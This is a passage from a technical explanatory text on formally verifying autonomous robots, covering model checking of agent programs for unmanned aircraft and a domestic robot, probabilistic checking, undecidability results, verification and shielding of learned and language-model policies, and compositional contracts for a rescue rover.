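Pilots in the United Kingdom must follow a legal code called the Rules of the Air, which engineers can use as a source of requirements. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans to control an unmanned aircraft and checked it against three of the rules. The aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on, must make its turns to the left near an airfield unless told otherwise, and must not taxi without permission.

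The first two rules can conflict. To test the method, the researchers removed the priority given to collision avoidance over navigation. Near an airfield, the faulty aircraft would start turning right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the first rule.

The researchers then improved the agent to account for an oncoming aircraft's intentions. If the aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn to its left, and a sensible pilot would turn left as well. Turning left violates the original formula, so the researchers replaced it with separate formulas for when the oncoming aircraft intends to turn right, when it intends to turn left and when its intention is unknown. The improved agent satisfied all three. The researchers had to decide for themselves whether breaking the written rule was good flying, because the checker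 could not determine this.

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a larger study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, formalised 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot. One property was that the agent must have a belief about its fuel level before it starts to taxi. Another was that it must eventually stop trying to complete a mission it believes is complete, an instruction no human pilot would need.

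Most of the properties held when the researchers first checked them, but some did not. One that failed required the agent to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level:

□(B fuel level ⇒ ◇ ¬B fuel level)

AJPF found a violation after searching 28 states in just under six minutes. The agent requested its fuel level at three points in the mission but deleted the old value at only two of them, so it could hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route it did not have enough fuel to complete. The researchers added the missing deletion, and the corrected program passed after AJPF searched 365 states in almost two hours.

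The agent had already flown in a flight simulator, but the error went unnoticed because the simulated aircraft always had plenty of fuel. This is good evidence that checking the program can reveal errors that simulation misses, although a simulated flight with little fuel might also have revealed this one.

The formulas are weaker than the rules they represent. For the rule about head-on approaches, the researchers verified that if the agent believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe that it has entered its "emergency avoid" phase. They assumed that the sensors were accurate, that the route planner would then choose a right turn and that the flight controls would carry it out. The formula also sets no time limit, so an agent that waited a minute before reacting could still satisfy it.

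The rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart involves a distance, so the researchers could not check it with on-off alerts alone. They added a simple physical model in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft and never turns. They checked every sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps, and the rule held each time. But at the longest range, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model and only 820 feet apart in the flight simulator. The modelled aircraft had been turning instantly. With a realistic turning rate, the rule again held at every range, and the modelled distance at the longest range fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator.

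The extra detail also made the check less general, because the physical model contained only one kind of encounter. A simple alert that can switch on or off at any time covers every encounter the sensor might report. Webster and his colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

### A domestic assistant

The Care-O-bot is a mobile robot with an arm and a tray, designed as a kind of butler. At the University of Hertfordshire, it works in a house with sensors that detect, for example, whether the fridge is open or someone is sitting on the sofa. *Verifying Autonomous Robots* describes how Dixon's group checked the 31 default behaviours that control it. Each behaviour has a precondition, a list of actions and a priority between 0 and 90. If the fridge has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet told the user, a behaviour with priority 60 sends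 it to the living room to say "The fridge door is open!"

The group translated the behaviours by hand into a model for NuSMV, a general-purpose model checker. The model had 130,593 reachable states. One property was that if the fridge is open and the user does not know, the robot will eventually go to the living room and then announce that it is open. NuSMV found this property false in general, but true when the robot had already scheduled the fridge behaviour. The robot therefore always delivers the warning once it has scheduled the behaviour, but it may never schedule it.

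Each check took about 12 seconds, whereas AJPF needed two hours for 365 states of the aircraft program. NuSMV worked on a simplified model, while AJPF had to execute the interpreter's Java code to get from one state to the next. Similarly, in the first aircraft study by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, a simple model took milliseconds to check and the Gwendolen agent took minutes or hours. A simplified model is faster to check, but somebody has to show that it matches the robot. Dixon reports that her group needed a lot of close work with the Hertfordshire team to understand how the robot executed its behaviours. They later wrote a tool to translate the behaviours into a model automatically.

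The group did find a small bug in the Care-O-bot, a wrongly set flag, but they found it by reading the behaviours, not with the model checker. They had mostly checked scheduling and priorities, and Dixon says it would be better to check properties based on the robot's requirements. Webster, Dixon and colleagues did this with a different model of the same robot in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2016). They verified four such properties, then refined their model of the surroundings three times to make it more accurate.

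### When some failures are acceptable

An ordinary model checker does not account for how likely events are, so it reports that the hospital robot may fail to clear the fire exit even if failure is very unlikely. That report is of little use if the hospital has accepted a 1% chance of failure. A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely the failure is. Dixon's colleagues used one called PRISM on a robot that hands table legs to a person. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers should succeed. Webster, Fisher and colleagues also added probabilities to their aircraft model in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*.

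The hospital's requirement was that after a fire alarm, the robot must clear the exit within 10 seconds with probability at least 0.99. Suppose each attempt to back away takes 2 seconds and succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If x(k) is the probability of success with k attempts left, then:

x(0) = 0

x(k) = 0.6 + 0.4 × x(k − 1)

The robot has time for five attempts. The successive values are 0.6, 0.84, 0.936, 0.974 and 0.98976, so the robot narrowly fails the requirement.

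Now suppose the robot can also ask people to move, which takes 4 seconds and works with probability 0.9. The checker can find the best choice by working backwards from the deadline.

| Seconds left | Back away first | Ask first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 (too late) |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.984 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Each entry assumes that the robot makes the best choices afterwards. For example, with 8 seconds left, asking succeeds with probability 0.9, and if it fails, the robot still has a 0.9 chance in the last 4 seconds. That gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A robot that follows the table clears the exit with probability 0.996 and meets the requirement.

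The result is accurate only if the probabilities are. If a heavy trolley is behind the robot, all its attempts to back away will fail for the same reason, and the true chance of success will be lower than calculated. Probabilistic checking is therefore most useful when a requirement allows some failures and somebody has measured how often they occur. If the failure rates are unknown, or no failure is acceptable, ordinary model checking is better because it does not need those rates.

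### Generating the program from the specification

The table is already a small controller that the checker computed from a goal and a list of possible actions. Reactive synthesis does the same for temporal-logic specifications without probabilities, by searching for a winning strategy in the realisability game between the program and its environment.

For "always" requirements, the computer starts with every state that does not violate the specification. It removes any state in which some input from the surroundings would make every possible output lead to a violation or to a state already removed, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. If the starting state remains, the controller only has to choose outputs that keep it among the remaining states. For a robot that must never run out of power, the computer would first remove the states in which the robot has too little charge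 to reach the charger, then the states from which the surroundings could force it into one of those. The resulting controller turns the robot back while it still has enough charge.

Synthesis would have prevented the priority error in Dennis's example. Suppose an engineer writes these requirements:

□(obstacle ⇒ stop)

□(path ⇒ follow)

□¬(stop ∧ follow)

No program can satisfy all three requirements when both predicates are true, so the computer reports that the specification is unrealisable. The engineer has to choose a priority, for instance by changing the second requirement to □((path ∧ ¬obstacle) ⇒ follow). The computer can then generate a program. But the specification does not cover the case with no obstacle and no path, so the generated program might try to follow a path that isn't there, a mistake a human programmer would probably have avoided without being told.

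Synthesis suits small controllers with complete specifications, such as one that decides who may use a lift. For full linear temporal logic, the computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, although restricted forms of the logic require much less computation. Model-checking a hand-written program is usually more practical when the program already exists or its behaviour depends on a lot of unwritten good practice.

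### Correct choices from false beliefs

A robot can make the correct choice given its beliefs and still injure someone. If the detector misses the patient in the wheelchair, the robot keeps driving, and its decision program still satisfies every formula about its beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that their search robot may miss a survivor under the rubble and leave. They say the robot is not incorrect in that case, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. They compare it to a person, who would be regarded as acting safely if they competently took account of all the information available to them.

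This would be a poor defence if the proof about decisions were the only evidence, but Fisher and his colleagues treat the accuracy of the beliefs as a separate question. For Dennis's robot, the two claims fit together like this:

Decisions: □(B obstacle ⇒ ◇ A stop)

Perception: □(obstacle ⇒ ◇ B obstacle)

Together: □(obstacle ⇒ ◇ A stop)

The model checker proves that the robot chooses correctly given what it believes. Trials support the separate claim that it detects obstacles, usually only as a detection rate. If the robot hits an obstacle, investigators can check whether it believed the obstacle was there. If it did not, they should look at the detector. If it did, and the proof was sound, the fault must lie in something the proof did not cover, such as the brakes. The proof therefore helps locate the fault, but it does not settle legal liability. A manufacturer who knew that the detector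 missed wheelchairs could hardly escape liability by blaming the detector.

The division works less well when the decision program affects its own beliefs. A program that checked its obstacle sensor only once an hour would rarely have the belief that should make it stop. A specification can require a robot to look as well as react, as people expect of a careful driver. Webster, Cameron and colleagues included properties such as □◇ B polled(air traffic control), which means that the agent keeps checking for messages from air traffic control for as long as it runs. They included similar properties for fuel, navigation and four other subsystems.

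Their fuel error also shows that an agent can have a false belief even if its sensors are accurate. The agent used an old fuel reading that it had failed to delete. Engineers would have missed this error if they had only tested the sensor and verified that the agent chose correctly given its beliefs. They also need to verify how the program updates those beliefs.

On-off beliefs also prevent the agent from being cautious when it is unsure. If the detector gives a 40% chance that a person is ahead, the predicate may still be false, and the agent then has no reason to slow down. Fisher, Dennis and Webster want to extend their method to verify that the agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely than its other options to lead to a bad situation.

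### What no algorithm can decide

A computer can check these programs, but no general tool can correctly decide, for every robot's program and every requirement, whether the program meets the requirement. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) prove this in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, a technical report from Utrecht University.

In their model, a robot repeats a cycle forever: it reads its inputs, does a limited amount of computation and produces an output. Its behaviour is the set of all endless sequences of inputs and outputs it could generate, and it satisfies a property if every such sequence does. A property is non-trivial if some robots satisfy it and others do not, for example "never drives into a person".

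The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose a tool could decide, for every robot, whether it satisfies "never drives into a person". For any program Q, we can build a robot that stands still while it runs a few steps of Q in each cycle, and starts driving into people if Q halts. This robot satisfies the property exactly when Q never halts, so the tool could decide whether any program halts, contradicting Turing's result. If standing still violates the property, we reverse the construction so that the robot behaves well while Q is running and stands still once Q halts.

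The theorem applies to properties that meet two conditions. First, adding idle time to the start of a sequence that violates the property must not make the sequence satisfy it. Second, if an entirely idle sequence violates the property, adding activity before it must not make the resulting sequence satisfy the property. "Makes at least one delivery" fails the second condition, because a robot could make a delivery and then stand still. A similar argument still works for that property, using a robot that makes its first delivery only if Q halts.

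Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also prove that letting the verifier test the robot for a limited time does not help, because a robot that can see the verdict could do the opposite afterwards. They conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", which are meant to stop a robot from acting unethically during operation. That conclusion seems too strong, because a governor that blocks forbidden commands one at a time does not have to determine in advance how the robot's whole program will behave.

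The theorem shows that no single method works for all robot programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular robot. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume that the robots can run any computation, with no limit on memory. If a program has finitely many states, a model checker can eventually visit them all and give a definite answer. Dennis's robot has four cases to check, and the Care-O-bot model has 130,593 states.

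Every real robot has finite memory and therefore a finite number of states, but in practice there are too many to search. One kilobyte can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. To get a search that finishes, engineers have to leave details out of the model, and the proof then covers only what remains. Dixon's group left out most of the timing details and did not model the person in the house. Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked only whole-metre sensor ranges and a single mission. Their agent numbered its fuel readings, so on an endless mission it could keep reaching new states and the search might never finish.

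Engineers can leave out less if they keep the decision program small from the start, with few predicates and a fixed amount of memory. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen similarly conclude from their theorem that designers should use methods that make a system correct by construction, because they cannot count on verifying an arbitrary program afterwards.

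## Checking decisions made by learned policies and language models

A checker could go through every choice of the hospital robot's decision program because the program received only a few predicates. A learned policy, a trained model that maps observations to actions, may have no predicates. For robots with arms, many researchers now use vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the tray" and output movements directly.

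### No beliefs to inspect

Suppose the hospital replaces its robot's detector, decision program and planner with one trained network, and the new robot drives into the patient in the wheelchair. With the old robot, investigators could look up whether *person ahead* was true at the time. The new network turns each image into a long series of intermediate numbers and then into a wheel speed, and none of those numbers is labelled "person". Engineers could train a second network to estimate from the numbers whether the first had detected the patient. But the second network could be wrong, and even if it was right, the first might not have used that information to set the speed.

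This makes it hard to check what the components can do separately from whether the decisions are correct. In the old robot, failing to detect the patient and detecting the patient but ignoring them were different faults with different repairs. In the new one, engineers see only that an image went in and the wrong speed came out. The usual repair is more training on similar scenes, which can also change how the robot behaves elsewhere. Engineers can still specify how the robot must move and check whether it moves that way.

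### What a proof has to cover

Manganaris and colleagues describe the verification of learned policies as a single problem. For every initial state in a set I, the controller π, working in its environment, must produce only trajectories τ that satisfy the specification φ. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through. In symbols, with ⊨ for "satisfies":

for every s₀ in I and every trajectory τ that π can produce from s₀: τ ⊨ φ

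Local robustness concerns a network's output for images close to a given one. A learned policy's actions also change what the robot senses next, so proving that the policy satisfies φ requires a model of the robot's motion and surroundings as well. Because φ doesn't include beliefs, a learned policy violates it if the robot hits someone it failed to detect, even though a belief-desire-intention agent that did the same may still have chosen correctly given its beliefs.

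The survey groups the methods into three families by the properties they can handle.

| Family | Method | Typical property | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete abstraction | Divide the possible states into cells and model-check the moves between them | Almost any temporal-logic formula, such as "keep returning to the charger for ever" | The number of cells |
| Reachability | Calculate a set that contains every state the robot could reach | "Reach the ward and never enter the stairwell" | Errors that grow with each step |
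| Certificate functions | Find a function of the state that rules out a violation | Stay in a safe region for ever, or settle at a target | Finding the function and proving that it works everywhere |

Discrete abstraction can handle the widest range of formulas, but it becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. If 12 numbers describe a drone's state and engineers divide each into ten intervals, they get a trillion cells. Manganaris and colleagues also consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that cells can represent the environment faithfully. Most recent work therefore uses the other two families, which handle fewer kinds of property but larger systems. Some researchers have extended reachability to signal temporal logic by constructing a network that maps each initial state to the margin by which the resulting run satisfies or violates the formula. They then check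 whether any initial state gives a negative margin, which would mean a violation.

### One step of a reachability calculation

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a closed door and must stay at least 0.2 metres away. Once a second, it measures its distance d and a trained network sets its speed for the next second. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the network has learned to output half the distance, so v = 0.5d. After one second the distance is:

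d′ = d − v

The robot starts between 1 and 2 metres from the door, so its speed is between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. The simplest method uses only these two ranges, so it calculates the smallest possible d′ as 1 − 1 = 0 and the largest as 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. This range includes distances below 0.2, so the tool reports a possible violation.

This is a false alarm, because the calculation combined the position of a robot 1 metre away with the speed of a robot 2 metres away. The speed is always half the distance, so d′ = 0.5d. The robot really ends up between 0.5 and 1 metre from the door.

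The range from 0 to 1.5 is an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If the set contains no unsafe state, the robot is safe for that step. If it does contain one, engineers don't yet know whether the robot could reach it.

Splitting the starting range removes this alarm. For starting distances of 1 to 1.5 metres, d′ is at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. For 1.5 to 2 metres, it is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Both are above 0.2. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy, used by the tool that won the 2026 network verification competition. The tool bounds each result with linear expressions in the original input instead of plain ranges, so the bounds account for how speed depends on distance. In this example, that gives the exact answer.

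Without such remedies, the errors build up. Starting the second step from the range 0 to 1.5 gives a range of −0.75 to 1.5, which includes positions up to 75 centimetres beyond the closed door. The true range is 0.25 to 0.5.

An actual violation occurs in the third second, when a robot that started 1 metre from the door is only 12.5 centimetres from it. A correct proof for the first two seconds would not have revealed this, because a reachability proof usually covers only the steps that somebody calculated.

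### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can show that a robot stays safe for ever without calculating each step. It is a function h of the robot's state x that meets three conditions:

1. Every state with h(x) ≥ 0 is safe.
2. The robot starts in a state with h(x) ≥ 0.
3. Wherever h(x) ≥ 0, ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x), for some fixed α > 0.

Here f describes how the state changes under the controller π, and the left side of the third condition is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. The condition allows h to decrease, but it must do so more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot decrease. Therefore h never becomes negative, and the robot never leaves the safe region.

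For the robot at the door, a natural choice is h(d) = d − 0.2. Suppose the network now adjusts the speed continuously instead of once a second. With v = 0.5d, the robot is still moving at 0.1 metres per second when it reaches the 0.2-metre limit, so the third condition fails. If the engineers retrain the network to output v = 0.5(d − 0.2), h falls at a rate of 0.5h, so the condition holds with α = 0.5. The robot slows down as it approaches the limit and never crosses it.

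For a more complicated robot, engineers often train a second neural network to serve as h. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so the network may violate them at other states. A verification tool then has to prove that the conditions hold throughout the region. If it finds a state where they fail, the engineers can add that state to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat the verification.

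Another kind of certificate, a Lyapunov function, shows that a robot eventually settles at a target. Its value is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it keeps falling as the robot moves. A hospital robot that never leaves the pharmacy could have a valid barrier certificate for avoiding people, but it could not have a Lyapunov function for reaching the ward.

### How large a system the tools can handle

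Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have mostly demonstrated step-by-step reachability calculations for learned policies on small simulated systems, such as a single drone or a simplified car. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) covers a larger system, a simulated swarm of six drones described by 72 numbers. It calculated the swarm's reachable positions over two seconds of flight in 0.2 seconds of computing time. The calculated ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs, a moderate over-approximation. The experiment tested the speed and precision of the calculation, not whether a trained controller kept the drones from colliding.

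Longer flights are harder to verify. When Shen and Chou extended the calculation to five times its usual length for a single drone with a trained controller, the reachable set became infinitely large, and therefore useless, for 42% of the trajectories. Splitting the starting range reduced that share to 24%.

The size of the network that represents h is a major limit on verifying barrier certificates. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds. An older solver, dReal, timed out on the same network. A smaller network with two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes because the method had to examine more than three million regions. Verification time therefore depends on the robot's motion as well as the network's size.

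Stability proofs can take longer. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), checking the main condition on a graphics processor took 5 to 8 minutes for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and 5 to 10 hours for a type of factory arm. The 2026 network verification competition also included a drone of this kind. Ladner and colleagues explain that its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof then applies to the approximation, and somebody still has to show how far the real drone can differ from it.

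The largest network that Vertovec and colleagues verified has about 66,000 weights, whereas VLA models have hundreds of millions or billions and take camera images as input. No current tool can prove that such a model keeps a robot safe. Engineers can instead leave the model unverified and check something smaller that it produces, such as its plan or next action.

### Checking a language model's plan

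A language model can plan for a robot by turning an instruction into steps such as "go to the pharmacy" and "pick up the medicine". A program can check these steps because they are symbolic, even though it is hard to inspect how the model arrived at them.

Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which become true afterwards. Suppose the hospital forbids the robot to carry medicine through the waiting room:

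□¬(carrying medicine ∧ in waiting room)

The language model proposes this plan:

| Step | State afterwards | Rule satisfied? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the medicine | In the pharmacy, carrying medicine | Yes |
| Go to the waiting room | In the waiting room, carrying medicine | No |
| Go to the ward | In the ward, carrying medicine | Yes |
| Hand over the medicine | In the ward, not carrying medicine | Yes |

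The robot could carry out every step and would reach its goal, but the checker rejects the plan because of the second step. The language model can then propose a route through the staff corridor. Checking one plan is quick because the checker goes through it only once, but the result applies only to that plan.

The order of the checks affects the measured rate of safety violations. *SLoSa* (2026), which describes how to train small language models as planners, tests a plan against the safety rules only after confirming that the robot could carry out the whole plan. An unsafe plan that fails an earlier check doesn't count as a safety violation. A model could therefore have a low violation rate because most of its plans are unusable, so readers should look at the violation rate together with the share of tasks completed.

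A plan can also satisfy every symbolic rule and still lead to unsafe movements, for example if the staff corridor is too narrow for the robot's turning circle. *EvoPlan* (2026) adds a second check for this. A language model proposes and repairs plans, and a validator checks them against the symbolic rules. A trajectory planner then turns each plan into a series of positions, which the system checks against a formula in signal temporal logic before the robot moves. The researchers ran the system in simulation and on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot. The system learned the formula's thresholds from demonstrations, so the second check's reliability is limited by the quality of those demonstrations.

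Other systems check at different times. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), SafeGate rejects unsafe commands before it generates any robot code, while Safety Chip checks each action as the language model proposes it. LogicGuard reviews completed runs and writes new rules to prevent the same mistakes, so the robot has to make a mistake before LogicGuard can forbid it. *LogicGuard* (2025) reports tests in simulation, where this is acceptable, but it would not be acceptable for a robot near patients. LogicGuard also removes rules that are triggered too often. This makes sense if a rule is too strict, but a planner that keeps attempting something dangerous would trigger a good rule just as often.

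### Replacing unsafe actions

A shield is a program between the policy and the motors. It lets safe actions through and replaces those that would violate a rule. Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from the door and its policy outputs a speed of 1 metre per second. The barrier condition limits the speed to 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2 metres per second, so the shield reduces it to 0.2. For an arm with several joints, the shield solves a small optimisation problem at each moment to find the permitted movement closest to the policy's output.

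*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) combines a shield with a proof. It divides the policy into a large model, which handles images and instructions, and a small network with two layers of 32 units, which chooses the final action. The small network receives a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 from the large model, along with readings from safety sensors, such as a laser scanner that measures distances.

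The researchers then verified the small network. A typical rule forbids certain actions when the sensor readings are in a given range. The proof must hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, including those it sends when it has misunderstood the scene. The verification tool divides the possible inputs into a certified region, where the small network obeys the rules by itself, and a remainder, where the shield checks each action.

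| Simulated task | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield | Actions replaced | Verification time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple test arena | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0.09% | 23 seconds |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% | 0.12% | 25 minutes |
| Indoor navigation, VLA model | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% | 1.13% | 45 minutes |
| Outdoor navigation | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% | 0.74% | 55 minutes |

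The shield prevented every violation, but it lowered the VLA version's success rate by 12 percentage points, which is more than four additional failed tasks for each violation avoided. It replaced only about one action in ninety, so a few interventions can stop a robot from finishing its task. A hospital might accept that tradeoff to prevent collisions with patients, but probably not to keep a robot from brushing against a curtain.

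On a real wheeled robot, the shielded policy reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but had a collision rate of 28%. By the formula for clean records, 18 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the shielded policy's collision rate is below about 15%.

The proof also has limits. The tool allowed up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe, and the shield does not check actions there, so a robot that spends much of its time in that 0.5% could break the rules often. The proof covers single decisions rather than whole trajectories, so a robot could obey a distance rule at every step and still hit a wall if the rule's threshold did not allow for braking distance. The shield also depends on its sensors. In the indoor simulation, the scanner had 11 rays across 180 degrees, which leaves gaps of about 30 centimetres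 at a distance of 1 metre, wide enough for the pole of a drip stand to fit between two rays.

Shields for robot arms have sometimes raised the task success rate. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a barrier function from live sensor data and used it to protect the whole arm and any object it held. On SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that places obstacles near the objects to be moved, their shield increased the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The VLA model also completed more tasks with the shield, probably because hitting an obstacle often ruins the task. An earlier shield, AEGIS, described in *VLSA* (2025), raised collision avoidance from 18.7% to 77.9% when the arm moved its gripper without rotating it, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when the arm could also rotate the gripper.

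Even the better of these shields let the arm collide in nearly 9% of runs. A valid barrier function, enforced exactly, would prevent all collisions, so some assumption must have been false in those runs, perhaps that the sensor data was accurate. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) tests another shield for VLA models. Its main measure is "safe-success", the share of runs in which the robot finishes the task without a collision. This is more informative than separate figures for success and collisions, because a robot that knocks over a glass while fetching a cup still counts as successful in the separate figures.

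### Modular or end-to-end?

Supporters argue that modular designs are easier to inspect and change. If the hospital adds a rule about fire exits, the engineers of a modular robot add a predicate and a plan, then run the model checker again. With an end-to-end policy, they would have to collect examples, retrain the network and repeat the trials, and still could not look up which rule the network had learned. Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off in which symbolic systems are often easier to verify and learned ones typically scale better.

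The case for learned policies is that nobody can write predicates and plans for everything a robot might meet. A network that receives the whole image could learn to slow down for a wet floor or a child about to run, even if no engineer had thought of either. Corsi and colleagues noticed that their VLA version could follow instructions worded differently from those in its training, but did not measure how often. With a decision program that has a fixed list of commands, someone would have to add each new wording.

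Supporters of learned policies can also point out that a proof about a modular robot's decisions does not rule out errors by its detector. A checked plan likewise depends on its symbols matching the world. If the gripper misses the medicine, the planner may still record *carrying medicine* as true. The robot then arrives at the ward without the medicine, even though its plan passed every check. If builders turn the staff corridor into a second waiting room and nobody updates the map, the robot will carry medicine past visitors without violating the formula.

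These are good reasons not to treat a modular robot as fully verified, but it is still easier to check than a large end-to-end policy. Engineers can find a wrong symbol by comparing each one with the world. They can also prove that the robot's priorities are in the right order, which they can't do for the end-to-end policy.

The best design depends on the rules the robot must obey. A shield can use a laser scanner to enforce a rule about distance, whatever policy controls the robot. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet handle a rule such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table, because the robot has to recognise the glass first. The fire-exit rule is similar, because a laser scanner can't distinguish an emergency exit from any other door. That rule calls for a modular design. A learned policy inside a shield is more practical for grasping medicine packets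 of different shapes, because nobody could write down all the rules for that task.

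## Combining component results into a claim about the whole robot

Suppose trials have confirmed the hospital robot's detection rate, a model checker has proved that its decision program always puts "stop" first, and the supplier has measured its braking distance. The hospital wants to know whether the robot will run into anybody, and none of these results is enough on its own to show this. The engineers need an argument that combines the results into a claim about the whole robot. That argument can fail even if every result is correct, because the results may not fit together.

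### Contracts for a search-and-rescue rover

Engineers can make component results fit together by writing a contract for each component that states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Dennis's *Verifying autonomous systems* applies contracts to a rover that searches a disaster area for injured or trapped people.

| Module | Job |
| --- | --- |
| Vision system | Helps the rover navigate |
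| Heat sensor | Detects sources of heat that might be people |
| Route planner | Suggests obstacle-free routes to the current target |
| Battery monitor | Tracks the remaining power |
| Goal agent | Chooses the target, which is either a place to search or the charger |
| Plan-execution agent | Chooses a route and carries it out, and asks for a recharge when power is low |

The rover should head for its charger when power is low, but no module can guarantee this by itself. The plan-execution agent registers that power is low, the goal agent selects the destination and the planner finds the route. Both agents are belief-desire-intention programs.

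The goal agent's contract has four parts:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs | Outputs of the vision system, the heat sensor and the plan-execution agent |
| Updates | The target *g*, the only variable the agent may change |
| Assumption | None |
| Guarantee | (g ≠ charger ⇒ g is the hottest position in GoalSet) ∧ (recharge ⇔ g = charger) |

GoalSet contains the positions the rover could search, each with its heat reading. The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when", so the agent must choose the charger if the rover needs a recharge and must not choose it otherwise.

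Two rules connect the modules. Let C↓ mean that module C receives an input, C↑ that it produces an output, A its assumption and G its guarantee. The first rule is:

A ∧ C↓ ∧ φ ⇒ ◇(G ∧ C↑ ∧ φ)

If a module receives an input while its assumption holds, it eventually produces an output and its guarantee holds. The extra statement φ can be anything that does not involve the variables the module updates. It records known facts that are still true when the module finishes, because the module cannot change them.

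The second rule is that if C₁ produces an output and C₂ takes its input from C₁, then C₂ receives an input:

C₁↑ ∧ (C₁ is an input of C₂) ⇒ C₂↓

### From a low battery to the charger

Dennis describes the other modules' properties in words. If the battery is low and the target is not the charger, the plan-execution agent requests a recharge. If the target is the charger and the agent has a plan to get there, the agent follows that plan. Every route the planner suggests includes the current target.

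Now suppose the plan-execution agent receives a set of plans that all need more power than the rover has available.

1. By the first rule, the plan-execution agent eventually requests a recharge, so *recharge* is true.
2. By the second rule, the goal agent receives the request.
3. The first rule now applies to the goal agent, with *recharge* as φ. The goal agent cannot change *recharge*, so it is still true when the agent produces its output. The guarantee then makes the charger the target.
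4. By the second rule, the planner receives the new target.
5. By the first rule, with "g = charger" as φ, the planner eventually produces a set of routes that all include the charger.
6. By the second rule, the plan-execution agent receives this set. If the set is empty, there is no route to the charger. Otherwise the agent follows one of the routes, and that route includes the charger.

If the charger was already the target, only the last step is necessary. Several "eventually" steps in a row still amount to "eventually", so the conclusion is:

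□((all plans too long ∧ plan-execution agent receives them) ⇒ ◇((g = charger ∧ g ∈ plan) ∨ PlanSet = ∅))

PlanSet is the set of routes from the planner, and ∅ is the empty set. (In a preprint of the paper, the formula ends with PlanSet ≠ ∅. That would mean there is a route, contrary to the English version beside it, so it is probably a misprint.)

### Gaps in the rover's proof

The goal agent's contract covers every position, but Dennis acknowledges that AJPF, the checker for agent programs, verified the agent only for particular positions written into the test environment. AJPF's formulas cannot quantify over positions, so somebody still has to argue that the agent treats all positions alike.

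*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of an inspection rover in which a model checker could not verify the planner on grids larger than 4 × 4. The team then used Event-B, a method based on mathematical proof, to cover grids of any size, but had to replace the planner with a simplified model that may not behave exactly like the original.

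AJPF also proved that if the goal agent believes the rover needs a recharge, it targets the charger. The contract refers to *recharge* itself rather than to the agent's belief, so the argument needs the request to arrive and the agent to believe it. The second rule assumes that messages arrive.

The first rule assumes that nothing else changes while a module is working. If the battery reading rose briefly while the goal agent was choosing, and the plan-execution agent withdrew its request, step 3 would fail.

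The "no route" case also has a loophole. A planner that never suggested any routes would trivially meet its guarantee that every route it suggests includes the target. The rover would then satisfy the final formula without ever going to the charger. To rule this out, the planner must also guarantee that it finds a route whenever one exists.

The goal agent's contract needs an assumption too. If GoalSet were empty while the battery was full, no program could keep the guarantee, because the agent could not choose the charger and would have no other position it was allowed to choose. The engineers should either assume that GoalSet is never empty or specify what the agent does when it is.

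Even with these repairs, the formula shows only that the rover will plan to go to the charger. The route may be too long for the remaining power, or the rover may set off too late. To prove that the rover never runs out of power, the engineers would have to show that it requests a recharge while it can still reach the charger.

### Contracts for software that already exists

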